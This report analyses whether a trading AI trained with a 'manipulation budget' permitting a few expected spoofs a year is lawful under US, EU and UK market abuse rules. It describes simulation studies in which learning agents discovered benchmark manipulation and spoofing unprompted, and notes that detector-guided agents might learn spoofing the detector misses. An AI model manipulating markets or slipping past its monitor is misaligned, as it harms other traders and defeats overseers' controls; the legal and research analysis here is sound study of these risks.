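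The rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American securities brokers, are a harder case because frequency appears in the rule itself. The text that FINRA proposed in 2016, in *Exhibit 5* to its filing, prohibits member firms from "disruptive quoting and trading activity", which "shall include a frequent pattern" of certain facts.

In one such pattern, as FINRA described it when it adopted the rule, a trader posts a price better than the best one available. Another participant joins at the new price. The trader then sends an order on the opposite side of the market and trades against that participant.

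Taken alone, the provision might well not cover a broker that did this five times in a year, since five times in 250 trading days is hardly frequent. But the word "include" in it leaves room for other forms of disruptive activity, and the provision supplements Rule 5210, whose basic ban doesn't depend on frequency. According to FINRA's *Manipulative Trading*, Rule 5210 prohibits firms from publishing quotations unless they believe them to be bona fide. A bid that the trader means to cancel isn't bona fide, so even a single one breaks the rule.

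The pattern also affects which procedure FINRA can use. Along with the new provision, FINRA created a fast procedure for ordering a firm to stop permanently when it engages in a "frequent pattern or practice" of disruptive activity. It is reasonable to reserve a fast procedure for conduct that is frequent and easy to recognise. Someone who spoofs occasionally may escape that procedure but still face an ordinary disciplinary case.

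### Cases that regulators don't bring

Regulators can't pursue every violation, and they sometimes announce in advance which ones they will leave alone. The CFTC's 2013 guidance comes closest to excusing a violation where the agency writes that it does not intend to act against a person who, "purely by accident, makes a one-off trade" that violates bids or offers.

The CFTC's statement would not help the trader in the running example. It concerns category (A), which requires no intent, and the CFTC adopted it to soften a rule that would otherwise catch honest mistakes. Spoofing already requires an intent to cancel, so an accidental spoof is not an offence. The policy's five acts a year are also not accidents in any ordinary sense, because it commits them under a budget its designer gave it. What the designer's choice means for the firm's own state of mind is a matter of liability.

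The agency's staff have since offered leniency on broader terms. Under the CFTC's *New Division of Enforcement Policy on Cooperation* (2026), staff will not recommend an enforcement action if the offender meets all of these conditions:

1. It reports the misconduct voluntarily, promptly and before any known or imminent threat of exposure.
2. It cooperates fully with the investigation.
3. It analyses the root cause and corrects it.
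4. It compensates those it harmed and gives up its gains.
5. There are no aggravating circumstances that rule it out, such as intentional misconduct over an extended period or by a repeat offender.

An offender that fails to qualify only because of aggravating circumstances can still have its recommended penalty cut by 25% to 75%. The policy creates no legal rights and doesn't bind the commissioners, who make the final decision.

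A firm could not rely on this policy to run a manipulation budget. It would have to report its spoofing soon after learning of it and surrender the 35 of extra profit that the budget was meant to earn. It would also have to remove the budget, because the budget caused the misconduct.

How the CFTC uses its discretion also depends on its priorities. Skadden's *CFTC Enforcement Director Discusses Top Priorities, Insider Trading On Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that David Miller, the agency's enforcement director, named market manipulation as one of five priorities, with a focus on energy markets. He also said his division would bring cases for repeated or willful violations.

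Yet regulators drop some cases even when the alleged misconduct was extensive. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* describes a lawsuit in which the CFTC alleged spoofing across hundreds of futures trades within four months. In December 2025 the agency agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again.

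The chance that a regulator acts on a few spoofs may be low, which matters to a firm predicting its losses from enforcement. But if the CFTC drops a case, that does not establish that the conduct was lawful or stop the agency from suing another firm for the same thing. An allowance would have to let a trader know beforehand that its next spoof is legal.

### Whether each violation has its own penalty

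Penalties could create an allowance indirectly. If the first five spoofs in a year carried no penalty, a ban would look much like a budget, whatever its wording.

The Commodity Exchange Act has no such threshold. It caps the civil penalty for each violation, in most cases at $140,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or three times the offender's gain, whichever is greater. Every violation, including the first, can therefore increase the maximum total penalty.

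The CFTC doesn't have to impose the maximum penalty, and total penalties don't always rise in proportion to the number of violations. In its May 2026 settlement, *In the Matter of Sidney Lebental*, the agency found that the head of a bank's trading desk spoofed about 50 times between January and September 2019. He typically placed a genuine order for US government bonds, then placed false orders for related futures on the opposite side of the market, and cancelled the false orders once the genuine one was filled. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid a single penalty of $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban. The penalty averages about $4,000 per occasion, although the order doesn't explain how the agency set the total.

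Under the European Union's regulation, member states must let their regulators fine a company up to at least 15 million euros or 15% of its annual turnover for breaching Article 15, and an individual up to at least 5 million euros. Regulators must also be able to impose a fine of at least three times the profit, where they can determine it. They choose the actual amount after considering the gravity and duration of the breach, the profit, any previous breaches and other circumstances, rather than applying a fixed fine for each act. National law and practice determine whether five spoofs count as five breaches or as one continuing breach, but nothing in these articles exempts the first few.

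### Prices and sanctions

A profit-maximising trader can still treat a penalty as one more cost. Suppose that a regulator catches each spoof with probability q, takes back the extra 7 and adds a fine of three times that amount, or 21. The expected gain from a spoof is then:

> 7 − q × (7 + 21) = 7 − 28q

Spoofing is profitable on average if the regulator catches fewer than one spoof in four. If profits are in thousands of euros and the regulator imposes a larger fine of 15 million euros for each spoof it catches, it is profitable only if the regulator catches fewer than about one in 2,100.

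The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that firms ought to reason like this. In a 1982 article on takeover law, they wrote that managers may and should break economic regulations when it is profitable. They took the penalty as a measure of how much the legislature wanted firms to sacrifice to comply. If this is right, a manipulation budget is simply a plan to commit five violations and pay the penalties.

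Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) provides a way to test that view. It defines a price as what someone pays to do something permitted, and a sanction as a detriment the law imposes for doing something forbidden. The two can involve the same sum, but they usually have different structures. A price rises smoothly as a person does more of the activity, and ideally equals the harm to others. A sanction jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, and tends to be heavier for people who cross it deliberately or repeatedly, because they are harder to deter.

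The penalties for market manipulation are structured as sanctions rather than prices. Under Article 30, a regulator can order a firm to stop the conduct and not repeat it, suspend or withdraw the firm's authorisation, and permanently ban a manager after repeated breaches. A buyer isn't normally ordered never to buy the same thing again. Lebental's penalty comes closest to supporting Easterbrook and Fischel, because $4,000 an occasion could be a small amount for someone trading government bonds on a large scale, but the same order also required him to stop spoofing.

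Cooter also argues that lawmakers should use prices when officials can measure the harm an activity causes but don't know how much of the activity is desirable. They should use sanctions when officials know what people should do but can't accurately measure the harm caused when people don't do it.

Under this test, spoofing calls for a sanction. Officials don't need to calculate the right amount of spoofing, because it produces nothing of value that would justify allowing any. The trader's extra profit of 7 comes from people who traded at a distorted price. The wider harm, such as the loss of trust in the order book, is much harder to measure.

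The constrained learner's shadow price of 7 is a price in Cooter's sense, but it measures only what spoofing is worth to the firm, not the harm to other traders.

### Laws that do grant quantities

Lawmakers sometimes permit a quantity of something harmful. Under the EU's emissions trading system, for example, created by Directive 2003/87/EC, each allowance entitles its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Operators of power stations and factories must measure their emissions, have them independently verified, and surrender one allowance for every tonne. An operator with too few allowances can buy more from one with a surplus. An operator that still falls short pays a penalty of 100 euros a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and must also surrender the missing allowances later.

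Emissions that an operator covers with allowances are lawful under the scheme, not merely unpunished. The reasons for permitting them don't apply to spoofing. Factories emit carbon dioxide while making steel and cement that people need. A tonne also does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, so letting a clean factory offset a dirty one is sensible. Even this scheme counts the tonnes an operator actually emitted, whereas an expected-cost budget uses an average over what might have happened.

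Food law has a more limited tolerance. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes levels of natural or unavoidable defects at which it may take action against a food. For peanut butter, the level is an average of 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams. The agency accepts some defects because it is impractical for farmers and manufacturers to remove every trace of insects from a crop. That reason doesn't apply to spoofing, which a trader can always avoid.

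Manufacturers can't treat the defect levels as budgets, either, because they must keep defects to the lowest level currently feasible even when a product is already below the published figure. They also can't add clean food to dilute a batch with too many defects, because the law treats the mixture as adulterated whatever its final defect level. The plan with a single random draw in January relies on this kind of dilution.

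To create a legal manipulation budget like the emissions system, legislators would have to define a unit of manipulation, set a total, decide who receives the allowances and check how many each firm had used. Most importantly, they would have to make spoofing within the allowance lawful, so the trader on the other side would not have been legally wronged. The firm in the running example set its own budget without any such legislation.

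In the carbon market, EU law permits a limited amount of emissions but no manipulation. A power company can emit a million tonnes of carbon dioxide if it holds allowances for them. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits anyone from trading allowances before an auction with the effect of misleading the bidders or fixing the auction price at an artificial level.

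## What a nonzero budget means for a firm's liability

The firm in the running example could answer an accusation of spoofing by saying that its employees chose a ceiling on manipulation and an algorithm did the trading, so nobody there decided to spoof on any particular day. The strength of that defense depends on the state of mind each rule requires. The budget is strong evidence of what the firm knew but weaker evidence of what it wanted, and under some rules neither its knowledge nor its wishes matter.

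### The argument that the firm knows

An accuser could reason as follows:

1. The cost signal tracks manipulation.
2. The firm chose a budget above zero.
3. If manipulation pays better than honest trading, an optimal policy uses the whole budget.
4. The firm knows all of this, and knows that manipulation pays better.
5. So the firm knows that its trader will manipulate the market.

The second premise is documented. The firm might dispute the first by claiming that the budget only allows for the detector's mistakes, but that defence fails in the running example because the cost signal is always right.

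The third premise is a theorem about optimal policies, but firms deploy trained policies, which can miss a profitable manipulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues warn that estimation error can severely undermine opportunities to manipulate. So before training, a firm can honestly say it doesn't know whether its trader will find a way to profit from spoofing.

This is much harder to say after training. Many algorithms for CMDPs keep a running value of the multiplier λ and record the average cost per episode. If λ has settled near 7 and the average cost near 0.02 a day, the engineers can see that the trader is using its whole budget and would use more. If λ has settled at zero, a larger budget would add no profit. A firm that deploys the policy after seeing the first result knows far more than it did when it set the budget to 0.02. The live market may differ from the simulator, but that mostly casts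 doubt on the exact rate of spoofing.

The fourth premise is hard to establish because a company knows things only through its people, and the relevant knowledge may be split among them. The engineer who read the training logs may not have read Article 15, and the compliance officer may not know what a Lagrange multiplier is. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the sum as the bank's knowledge. Other American courts have refused to find fraudulent intent this way when no single employee had it. A small firm where one person picks the budget and reads the logs can't argue that its knowledge was divided.

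### From some act to a particular act

The argument's conclusion covers the whole year, but an offence consists of particular bids on a particular day. If the trader randomises every morning, it has a 2% chance of spoofing on any given day and a 9.6% chance of spoofing at least once in any given week. The chance that it has spoofed at least once passes 95% on day 149 and reaches 99.4% by the end of the year. The firm is therefore almost certain that its trader will spoof during the year, but it never knows on a given morning that the trader will spoof that day.

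The best-known definition of knowledge is in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, a person knowingly causes a result if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. Federal courts aren't bound by the code when they apply the spoofing ban, though they often consult it. The 99.4% chance of at least one spoof looks like practical certainty if the conduct is deploying the policy for a year, but the 2% chance clearly isn't if the conduct is letting the policy trade for one more day.

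What the firm knows about the coming year also depends on the plan, even when the budget d is the same. Under the plan with a single draw in January, the firm expects the same five acts but has only a 2% chance of seeing any. Under the plan that spoofs on every fiftieth day, anyone who inspects the policy can work out the dates in advance. A firm that runs 300 independent traders on the January plan can be 99.8% sure that at least one of them will spoof all year, although each trader's chance of doing so is still 2%.

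The legal scholar Kenneth Simons examined this kind of aggregation in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A company that builds enough skyscrapers or tunnels can be practically certain that some workers will die, but few people think it has knowingly killed them in the sense required for murder. Simons argues that such statistical knowledge is not equivalent to knowing that a particular act will harm someone, and that an actor who has it may not even be reckless. If the company took proper precautions and the risk to each worker was justified, it doesn't commit a crime by taking many such risks.

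This is the firm's best reply to the argument from knowledge, and I doubt it would survive a close comparison of the two cases.

 

The trading firm earns its extra 35 only when the trader spoofs, whereas the construction company gains nothing from a worker's death. The company also can't build the tunnel without some risk, but the trader can always trade honestly. So Simons's justification for each small risk doesn't apply to any of the 250 days.

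A closer comparison is a shopkeeper who programs a till to overcharge each customer with probability 2%. The shopkeeper doesn't know which customers will be overcharged, but hardly anyone would accept that as a defence. The plan is to overcharge every customer, on the condition that a random draw selects them. Under the American Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence is meant to prevent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who meant to kill drivers only if they resisted had the intent that the carjacking statute requires.

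The firm could object that the shopkeeper chose to overcharge, while it only set an upper limit. The philosopher Antony Duff proposed testing intent by asking whether the person would regard the plan as a failure if the result didn't happen. By that test, the firm may not intend any spoofing. In the rare year when the trader never spoofs, profit is 750 instead of the expected 785, but nobody at the firm would think the trader had malfunctioned.

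But the firm could have chosen a budget of zero. In the running example, the only difference between that and a budget of 0.02 is five expected acts of spoofing and the profit from them. It is hard to see why the firm would prefer 0.02 other than for the spoofing.

### Rules that require intent or recklessness

In the 2013 guidance that the court quoted in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, the CFTC interprets the American spoofing ban as requiring "some degree of intent, or scienter, beyond recklessness". A trader who is merely careless about whether an order will execute doesn't violate it.

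Knowledge is a more culpable state of mind than recklessness, so the guidance does not rule out a case based on what the firm knew. The statute is narrower because it refers to an intent to cancel. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*, the government must prove that this intent existed when the trader placed the order. A human trader has a state of mind at that moment, but when a policy places the order, the person who chose its budget may not know about it.

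Prosecutors and the CFTC can avoid this problem because the Commodity Exchange Act treats a person as a principal if they willfully cause an act that would be a violation had they performed it themselves. The software then needs no guilty mind, as long as the firm's people have one when they deploy the policy. Whether choosing d = 0.02 amounts to willfully causing the later bids is again the question of conditional intent, which no court appears to have decided for a trained policy.

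The CFTC's Rule 180.1 makes the problem easier for the agency. It prohibits anyone from "intentionally or recklessly" using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud in connection with futures and related contracts. Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, in *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, describe the wider reform of which the new rules were part as a dramatic expansion of the agency's power, which came just as banks were admitting to manipulating Libor, the interest rate benchmark. The CFTC can use the rule and the spoofing ban together. It accused Igor Oystacher and his firm 3Red of violating both with the same trading strategy. (In the 2016 decision, the judge refused the preliminary injunction that the CFTC wanted but restricted how the defendants could trade.)

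Recklessness under this rule means departing so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A firm that defined spoofing in code, measured how often its trader did it and then permitted five spoofs a year would struggle to claim it was unaware. The January plan doesn't help the firm much here either. A 2% chance of 250 spoofs is a small risk, but the firm takes it only to profit from the spoofs.

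### Rules that don't require intent

The UK's civil rules are stricter. The leading case concerned a scheme to ramp up the share price of Fundamental-E Investments, a small listed company. Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers that represented the Financial Services Authority (FSA), reports that the regulator found that the market-maker Winterflood and two of its brokers had committed market abuse by taking part. Winterflood argued that market abuse required an "actuating purpose", meaning that a wish to mislead the market had to drive the conduct.

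The tribunal, and then the Court of Appeal in *Winterflood Securities Ltd & Ors v The Financial Services Authority* (2010), held that the statutory definition of market abuse didn't require an intention to abuse the market. The test was objective, so the regulator could establish a breach from the conduct and its likely effect. The FSA then imposed its penalty of £4 million.

*FCA v Da Vinci Invest* (2015) applied the same statute to conduct much closer to spoofing. Three traders used accounts at Da Vinci Invest and related companies to place large orders that they didn't want to execute, and traded on the other side. They dealt in contracts for difference, which pay the change in a share's price without the trader owning the share. WilmerHale's *Case Note* explains that the statute still applied because the provider of such a contract invariably hedges by placing its own equivalent order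 for the shares, so an order for the contract can give the share market a false impression too.

The High Court imposed penalties of about £7.6 million on the companies and traders, and held the companies responsible for trading they had authorised others to do for them. If a company is responsible for human traders who deceived the market on its account, it would have difficulty denying responsibility for trades made by a policy it trained and deployed itself.

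Both cases arose under a statute that the Market Abuse Regulation replaced in 2016, but they still help in reading the newer text because Article 12(1)(a) also describes the effect of an order without mentioning the trader's purpose. On that reading, each misleading bid is a breach whether the firm planned it, permitted it or never thought about it, so a regulator doesn't need the argument from knowledge. The budget would matter when the regulator sets the penalty, because Article 31 lists the offender's degree of responsibility among the relevant circumstances.

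Legal scholars disagree about how far this solves the problem. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, an unfinished paper by Azzutti, argues that EU enforcement still depends on intent and should test for harm to the market instead. This is a fair criticism of the criminal rules, which member states have to apply only to intentional manipulation. It is less convincing for administrative fines, at least if other European courts read the definition as the English judges did.

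### Program design as proof of intent

In 2011, the futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. He wanted to trade only the small order. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud on the strength of this software, and a judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the result in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

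Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could trade against them, and that traders cancel orders constantly. In response, the court noted that his programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as the small order had filled completely, or as soon as another trader filled any part of a large order.

The last of these conditions was the most damaging. A trader who wants to buy 50 contracts is normally glad to have bought the first five. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the court found the design consistent with large orders that were "specifically designed to cancel" if they risked being filled. An ordinary conditional order is different because the trader wants it to execute if certain events occur.

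The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). The trading records fit his testimony, since other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and fewer than 0.1% of his large ones.

Writing the code isn't enough by itself to make a programmer liable, because the programmer doesn't automatically share the trader's purpose. In 2018 prosecutors charged another programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, over software he had built for a trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, and the government dropped the case.

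In the running example, "spoof" is a ready-made action, so someone at the firm has written code that places false bids and cancels them. That code is a Coscia program, and the policy only decides when to run it, so the firm would be in a very poor legal position.

A more realistic policy starts with ordinary actions such as buying, bidding and cancelling, and learns to combine them. It contains no readable rule for withdrawing an order that is about to fill. Investigators can still find the pattern by running the policy in a simulator and recording what it does when another trader approaches its bids. If it always withdraws them, that record is equivalent to Coscia's third condition. But since nobody asked for a decoy, no programmer can testify to such a request, as Park did.

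Courts have also looked for a programmer's state of mind outside criminal law. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) was a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that two sets of software had made at absurd prices. To decide what one party knew about the other's mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the trades. The judges relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. This reasoning fits less well with a policy that randomises and that learned its behaviour from data.

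The training specification partly fills the gap. Coscia asked Park for a decoy, whereas the firm had an optimiser find the most profitable policy with at most 0.02 expected acts of spoofing a day. A prosecutor would emphasise that the specification allowed spoofing and that the firm deployed the result. The defence would emphasise that the specification reduced spoofing, because without the ceiling the trader would have spoofed every day. Both descriptions are accurate, so the comparison with a zero budget is important for distinguishing the firm's efforts to prevent manipulation from its choice to allow some.

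### Algorithms that nobody told to manipulate

Without a budget, a document of this kind may not exist. Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman explored that possibility in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*. Rauterberg (2025) summarises their experiments in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a stock market with an order book. A learning agent trades in it and also holds a contract that pays according to a benchmark, the average price of all trades weighted by their volume. The other participants are background traders with private reasons to buy or sell, and in some versions a market-maker that stands ready to trade with anyone. The background traders use "zero-intelligence" strategies, which are simple rules with no learning or strategic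 planning.

The researchers trained agents with two methods, a deep Q-network and deep deterministic policy gradient. A deep Q-network uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action on a fixed list. In deep deterministic policy gradient, one network selects an action from a continuous range and a second estimates that action's value. Both methods used profit as the reward, and the researchers did not instruct the agents to affect the benchmark.

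Agents of both types learned the benchmark trade described at the start of this report, in which a trader loses money in the market but gains more on the contract. Rauterberg judges that the trade would plausibly have been unlawful if a human had done it on purpose. But under American securities law, a regulator must show both intent and a manipulative act. Here, every order was genuine and no person had the required intent.

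Manipulation is also harder to detect because of who gains and who loses from it. The manipulator loses money on its market trades, so the people who trade with it gain. The losers are mainly those on the other side of the benchmark contract, who may not be trading in the market. As Rauterberg notes, the other traders in the market therefore have little incentive to report the manipulator.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) reports a similar result from a simulation with a different technique, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the strategies that perform best. The algorithm found manipulative strategies although its builder did not intend to manipulate the market. Like Byrd's simulation, these experiments don't measure how likely a firm's own trader is to manipulate, but they show that manipulation is possible,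 which makes it harder for a firm to claim that it could not have foreseen the problem.

Regulators have since given similar warnings. In February 2025 Barr, by then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that AI agents that firms direct to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation (quoted in ALM, 2025). In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, listed poorly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents, because an agent that optimises the wrong objective could harm investors, firms or markets.

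The main legal effect of these statements is probably on what a firm can claim not to have known. None of them creates a new offence or deals with a budget for manipulation.

### Three firms compared

Suppose three firms train the trader from the running example. One uses no cost signal, one sets d = 0.02, and one sets d = 0. Assume that the cost signal is always correct and that each policy is optimal for its problem.

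| | No constraint | d = 0.02 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected acts of spoofing a year | 250 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected profit | 2,500 | 785 | 750 |
| Written evidence about manipulation | None at first | Permission for an expected five acts | An instruction to avoid it |
| US spoofing ban | Hard to prove intent at first | Strong evidence of knowledge; intent disputed | No violation |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Depends on what the firm knew or ignored | Recklessness likely | No violation |
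| UK and EU civil ban | About 250 misleading acts | About five | No violation |

The first two columns show the difficulty with rules based on intent. The unconstrained firm spoofs fifty times as often as the firm with a budget, but it may be harder to convict because it has no detector, no definition of spoofing and no number to explain. Its employees can say that they asked for profit and the algorithm chose the method. The firm with a budget measured its spoofing and removed 98% of it, but in doing so it produced the strongest evidence against itself.

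There is some evidence that people punish firms for this sort of candour. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had sold a product with a known safety risk. Jurors tended to punish companies for having weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, even when the company had put a high value on each life. A jury shown a spoofing budget of 0.02 might well react the same way.

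The unconstrained firm would soon lose this advantage. A trader that spoofs every day leaves a record of large cancelled orders, and within weeks its fill rates would look like Coscia's. Once an employee or an exchange notices, a firm that keeps running the policy does so knowingly. A firm that suspects the spoofing and avoids checking isn't safe either. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge when someone believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

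The law also does not penalise a firm merely for writing down a manipulation budget. The third firm's budget of zero is the best evidence it could have that it tried to comply. The second firm's budget counts against it because it is positive. A firm that gave up its detector to avoid creating evidence would lose the chance to show that it tried to comply, as the third firm can.

The first firm should be worse off than the second under every rule, but it isn't. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, an American bill from December 2023, would have corrected this for securities law. As Rauterberg describes it, the bill would have removed the need to prove scienter against someone who deploys an AI system, unless that person "took reasonable steps" to prevent the unlawful conduct. He considers the result close to a negligence standard.

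Under such a rule, the firm with no constraint would have no defence. The firm with a budget could point to a step that prevented 245 acts, but it would have to explain why it was reasonable to stop there when preventing the last five would have cost only 35. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Duties to control the trading system

European law already covers the unconstrained firm through a separate rule. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. These must ensure, among other things, that its trading systems "cannot be used for any purpose that is contrary to" the Market Abuse Regulation.

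This duty applies before anyone places a misleading order. A regulator that inspects the firm with no constraint can find a breach in the missing controls, without proving that any bid was false or that anyone intended it. The duty is also hard to reconcile with a positive budget. A firm that sets its control to allow an expected five acts of manipulation a year has not ensured that its system can't be used to manipulate. The firm could argue that "purpose" refers to a human aim and that nobody at the firm had a manipulative one. That argument is weaker for a firm with a budget than for one whose controls failed, because the budget makes permission to manipulate part of the system's design.

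The more practical rules in Delegated Regulation 2017/589 require firms to test an algorithm before deploying it, including for unintended behaviour, and to monitor their live trading for signs of manipulation with an automated surveillance system. A manipulation budget is hard to reconcile with both requirements. If testing shows that the algorithm spoofs at the permitted rate, it has failed the test unless the firm intended the spoofing, in which case the firm has supplied the evidence of intent that a criminal case was missing.

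Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation also requires firms that professionally arrange or execute transactions to report suspicious orders to the regulator without delay, and ESMA has interpreted this to include firms that trade for themselves. If the detector that supplied the cost signal in training also monitors live orders, the firm should expect to report orders from its own trading agent about five times a year.

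American duties are more scattered. The CFTC's Rule 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the CFTC can enforce the rule even if it can't prove spoofing. FINRA members have a comparable duty to supervise their trading, including their algorithms. But a firm that trades futures only with its own money may not have to register with the CFTC, in which case Rule 166.3 doesn't apply. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed controls for algorithmic traders, known as Regulation AT. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead.

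Article 17 also lets European regulators require a firm to give details of its algorithmic strategies, the limits on its trading system, its main compliance controls and its testing. A firm with a manipulation budget of 0.02 would have to list that figure among the limits.

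## Tolerating manipulation versus tolerating errors in detecting it

A firm with a budget of 0.02 could say that the budget is meant to allow for detector errors, not to permit manipulation. Even an honest trader will set off a few false alarms, and the budget stops training from penalising it for them. This defence fails in the running example, where the cost signal is always right, but a real firm's detector will sometimes be wrong.

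### Two meanings of one number

Suppose a detector flags a fraction t of the days on which a trader spoofs and a fraction f of its honest days. If the trader spoofs with probability p, the expected number of flags per day is

> p × t + (1 − p) × f

When the cost signal comes from a detector's flags, the constraint limits the total of correct and false flags. A trader that spoofs on 2% of trading days under a perfect detector is flagged about five times a year. An honest trader whose detector wrongly flags 2% of its days has the same count, although it never misled the market.

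The law treats the two firms differently. Article 15 prohibits manipulation, not false alarms, and the rules on surveillance allow for them. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the UK's copy of the EU rules on algorithmic trading, requires firms to review their surveillance at least once a year, including its ability to minimise false positive and false negative alerts. A firm can therefore tolerate some mistaken flags without tolerating any manipulation, but a limit on the total number of flags doesn't distinguish between the two.

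### Why a per-step cost misses some offences

The cost c(s, a) depends on one state and one action, but few offences can be defined that way. In *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, Ashton (2021) sorts laws by what a learning agent would need to know to obey them. The table applies his categories to trading. The examples of disorderly markets and spoofing are his.

| Kind of law | Example from trading | What the cost has to depend on |
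|---|---|---|
| Ban on a state | A cap on the size of a position | The current state |
| Ban on causing a state | The UK rule against algorithms that contribute to disorderly markets | Whether the trader's own orders caused the disorder |
| Ban on a sequence of actions | Repeatedly placing and cancelling orders in a prohibited pattern | Past actions |
| Ban on reaching a state by certain actions | Buying before the close to raise an index | Past actions and their effect on the price |
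| Inchoate offence (one that is complete before any harm occurs) | Attempted manipulation | What would probably have followed |
| Offence of intent | The American ban on spoofing | The trader's purpose |

Only the cap on positions fits c(s, a) without modification. A designer can handle rules about sequences by adding the recent history to the state, although Ashton warns that the state becomes unwieldy when many such rules apply.

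Causation is harder to establish. If the price rises after a trader's false bids, the rise counts against the trader only if the bids contributed to it, and the price might have risen anyway. Determining whether the bids contributed requires a model of what the market would have done without them.

Ashton proposes that an agent directly intends an outcome if its action foreseeably causes the outcome and the agent desires it. A learning agent's estimates of each state's value give some evidence of what it desires. But he notes that many agents learn without a model of the world, so they don't explicitly expect any outcome. A cost based on orders alone is the same for two traders who place and cancel identical bids, even if one did it to mislead and the other because news arrived.

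A detector avoids these questions by looking for patterns that usually accompany the offence. It can therefore flag an honest trader whose orders fit those patterns and miss a manipulator whose orders don't.

### Byrd's detector

Byrd's 2022 experiment tested a detector and its use in training. His simulated market contained 500 traders that placed random bids and offers around a private valuation, 500 that traded when the price moved away from their valuation, and the ten order-book traders that spoofing exploits. He first ran 1,160 simulated days to check that his hand-programmed spoofer was profitable.

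The simulations produced 2,611,707 sequences of twenty actions, of which 84,666 (3.2%) came from the spoofer. Byrd labelled every sequence from the active spoofer as spoofing and all others as clean, so the labels identify who sent the orders, not whether a particular sequence was deceptive. He kept 20% of the sequences for testing and compared six neural networks on the rest. The networks needed only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. Adding price and quantity didn't improve accuracy.

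He chose a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns over time. On the test data it made 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

Those error rates are probably lower than they would be on a real exchange. In one of the other networks, the sequence of placing and cancelling orders was almost enough alone to identify the spoofer. Honest market-makers on a real exchange cancel orders constantly, so the sequence would be much weaker evidence.

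### Training agents with the detector

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value Q of each action in each state. He trained the agents for ten simulated days, then tested them for ten. He used the detector's score, a number between 0 and 1, to guide some of the agents in one of two ways.

Reward shaping reduces the reward for closing a profitable position:

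> adjusted reward = reward × (1 − score)

The agent normally picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. With action reranking, it adds each possible action to its recent history, the detector scores the resulting sequence, and the action's probability becomes proportional to e^(Q × (1 − score)).

The results below are average dollars per simulated day.

| Agent | Mean detector score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' result |
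|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learner with no way to cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Learner without guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

Byrd concludes that the guided learners earned a high profit without learning to spoof. Their mean detector scores of 0.043 and 0.072 are far below 0.755, but a mean score doesn't measure how often a learner spoofs. A mean of 0.043 could come from scores of 1 on 4.3% of sequences and 0 on the rest, or from a score of 0.043 on every sequence, which would never trigger an alarm set at 0.5. We therefore can't compare these figures with a budget of 0.02 acts a day.

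Byrd also used the same detector to train the guided agents and to evaluate them. If an agent had learned a kind of spoofing that the detector didn't recognise, the evaluation would still have shown success. He acknowledges that his method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

### Why the guided agents earned so much

The guided learners earned about forty times as much as the honest policy, but this may not be due to manipulation. They could place bids below the current price and cancel them, which the honest policy never did, and traders often use such bids honestly to buy at a lower price.

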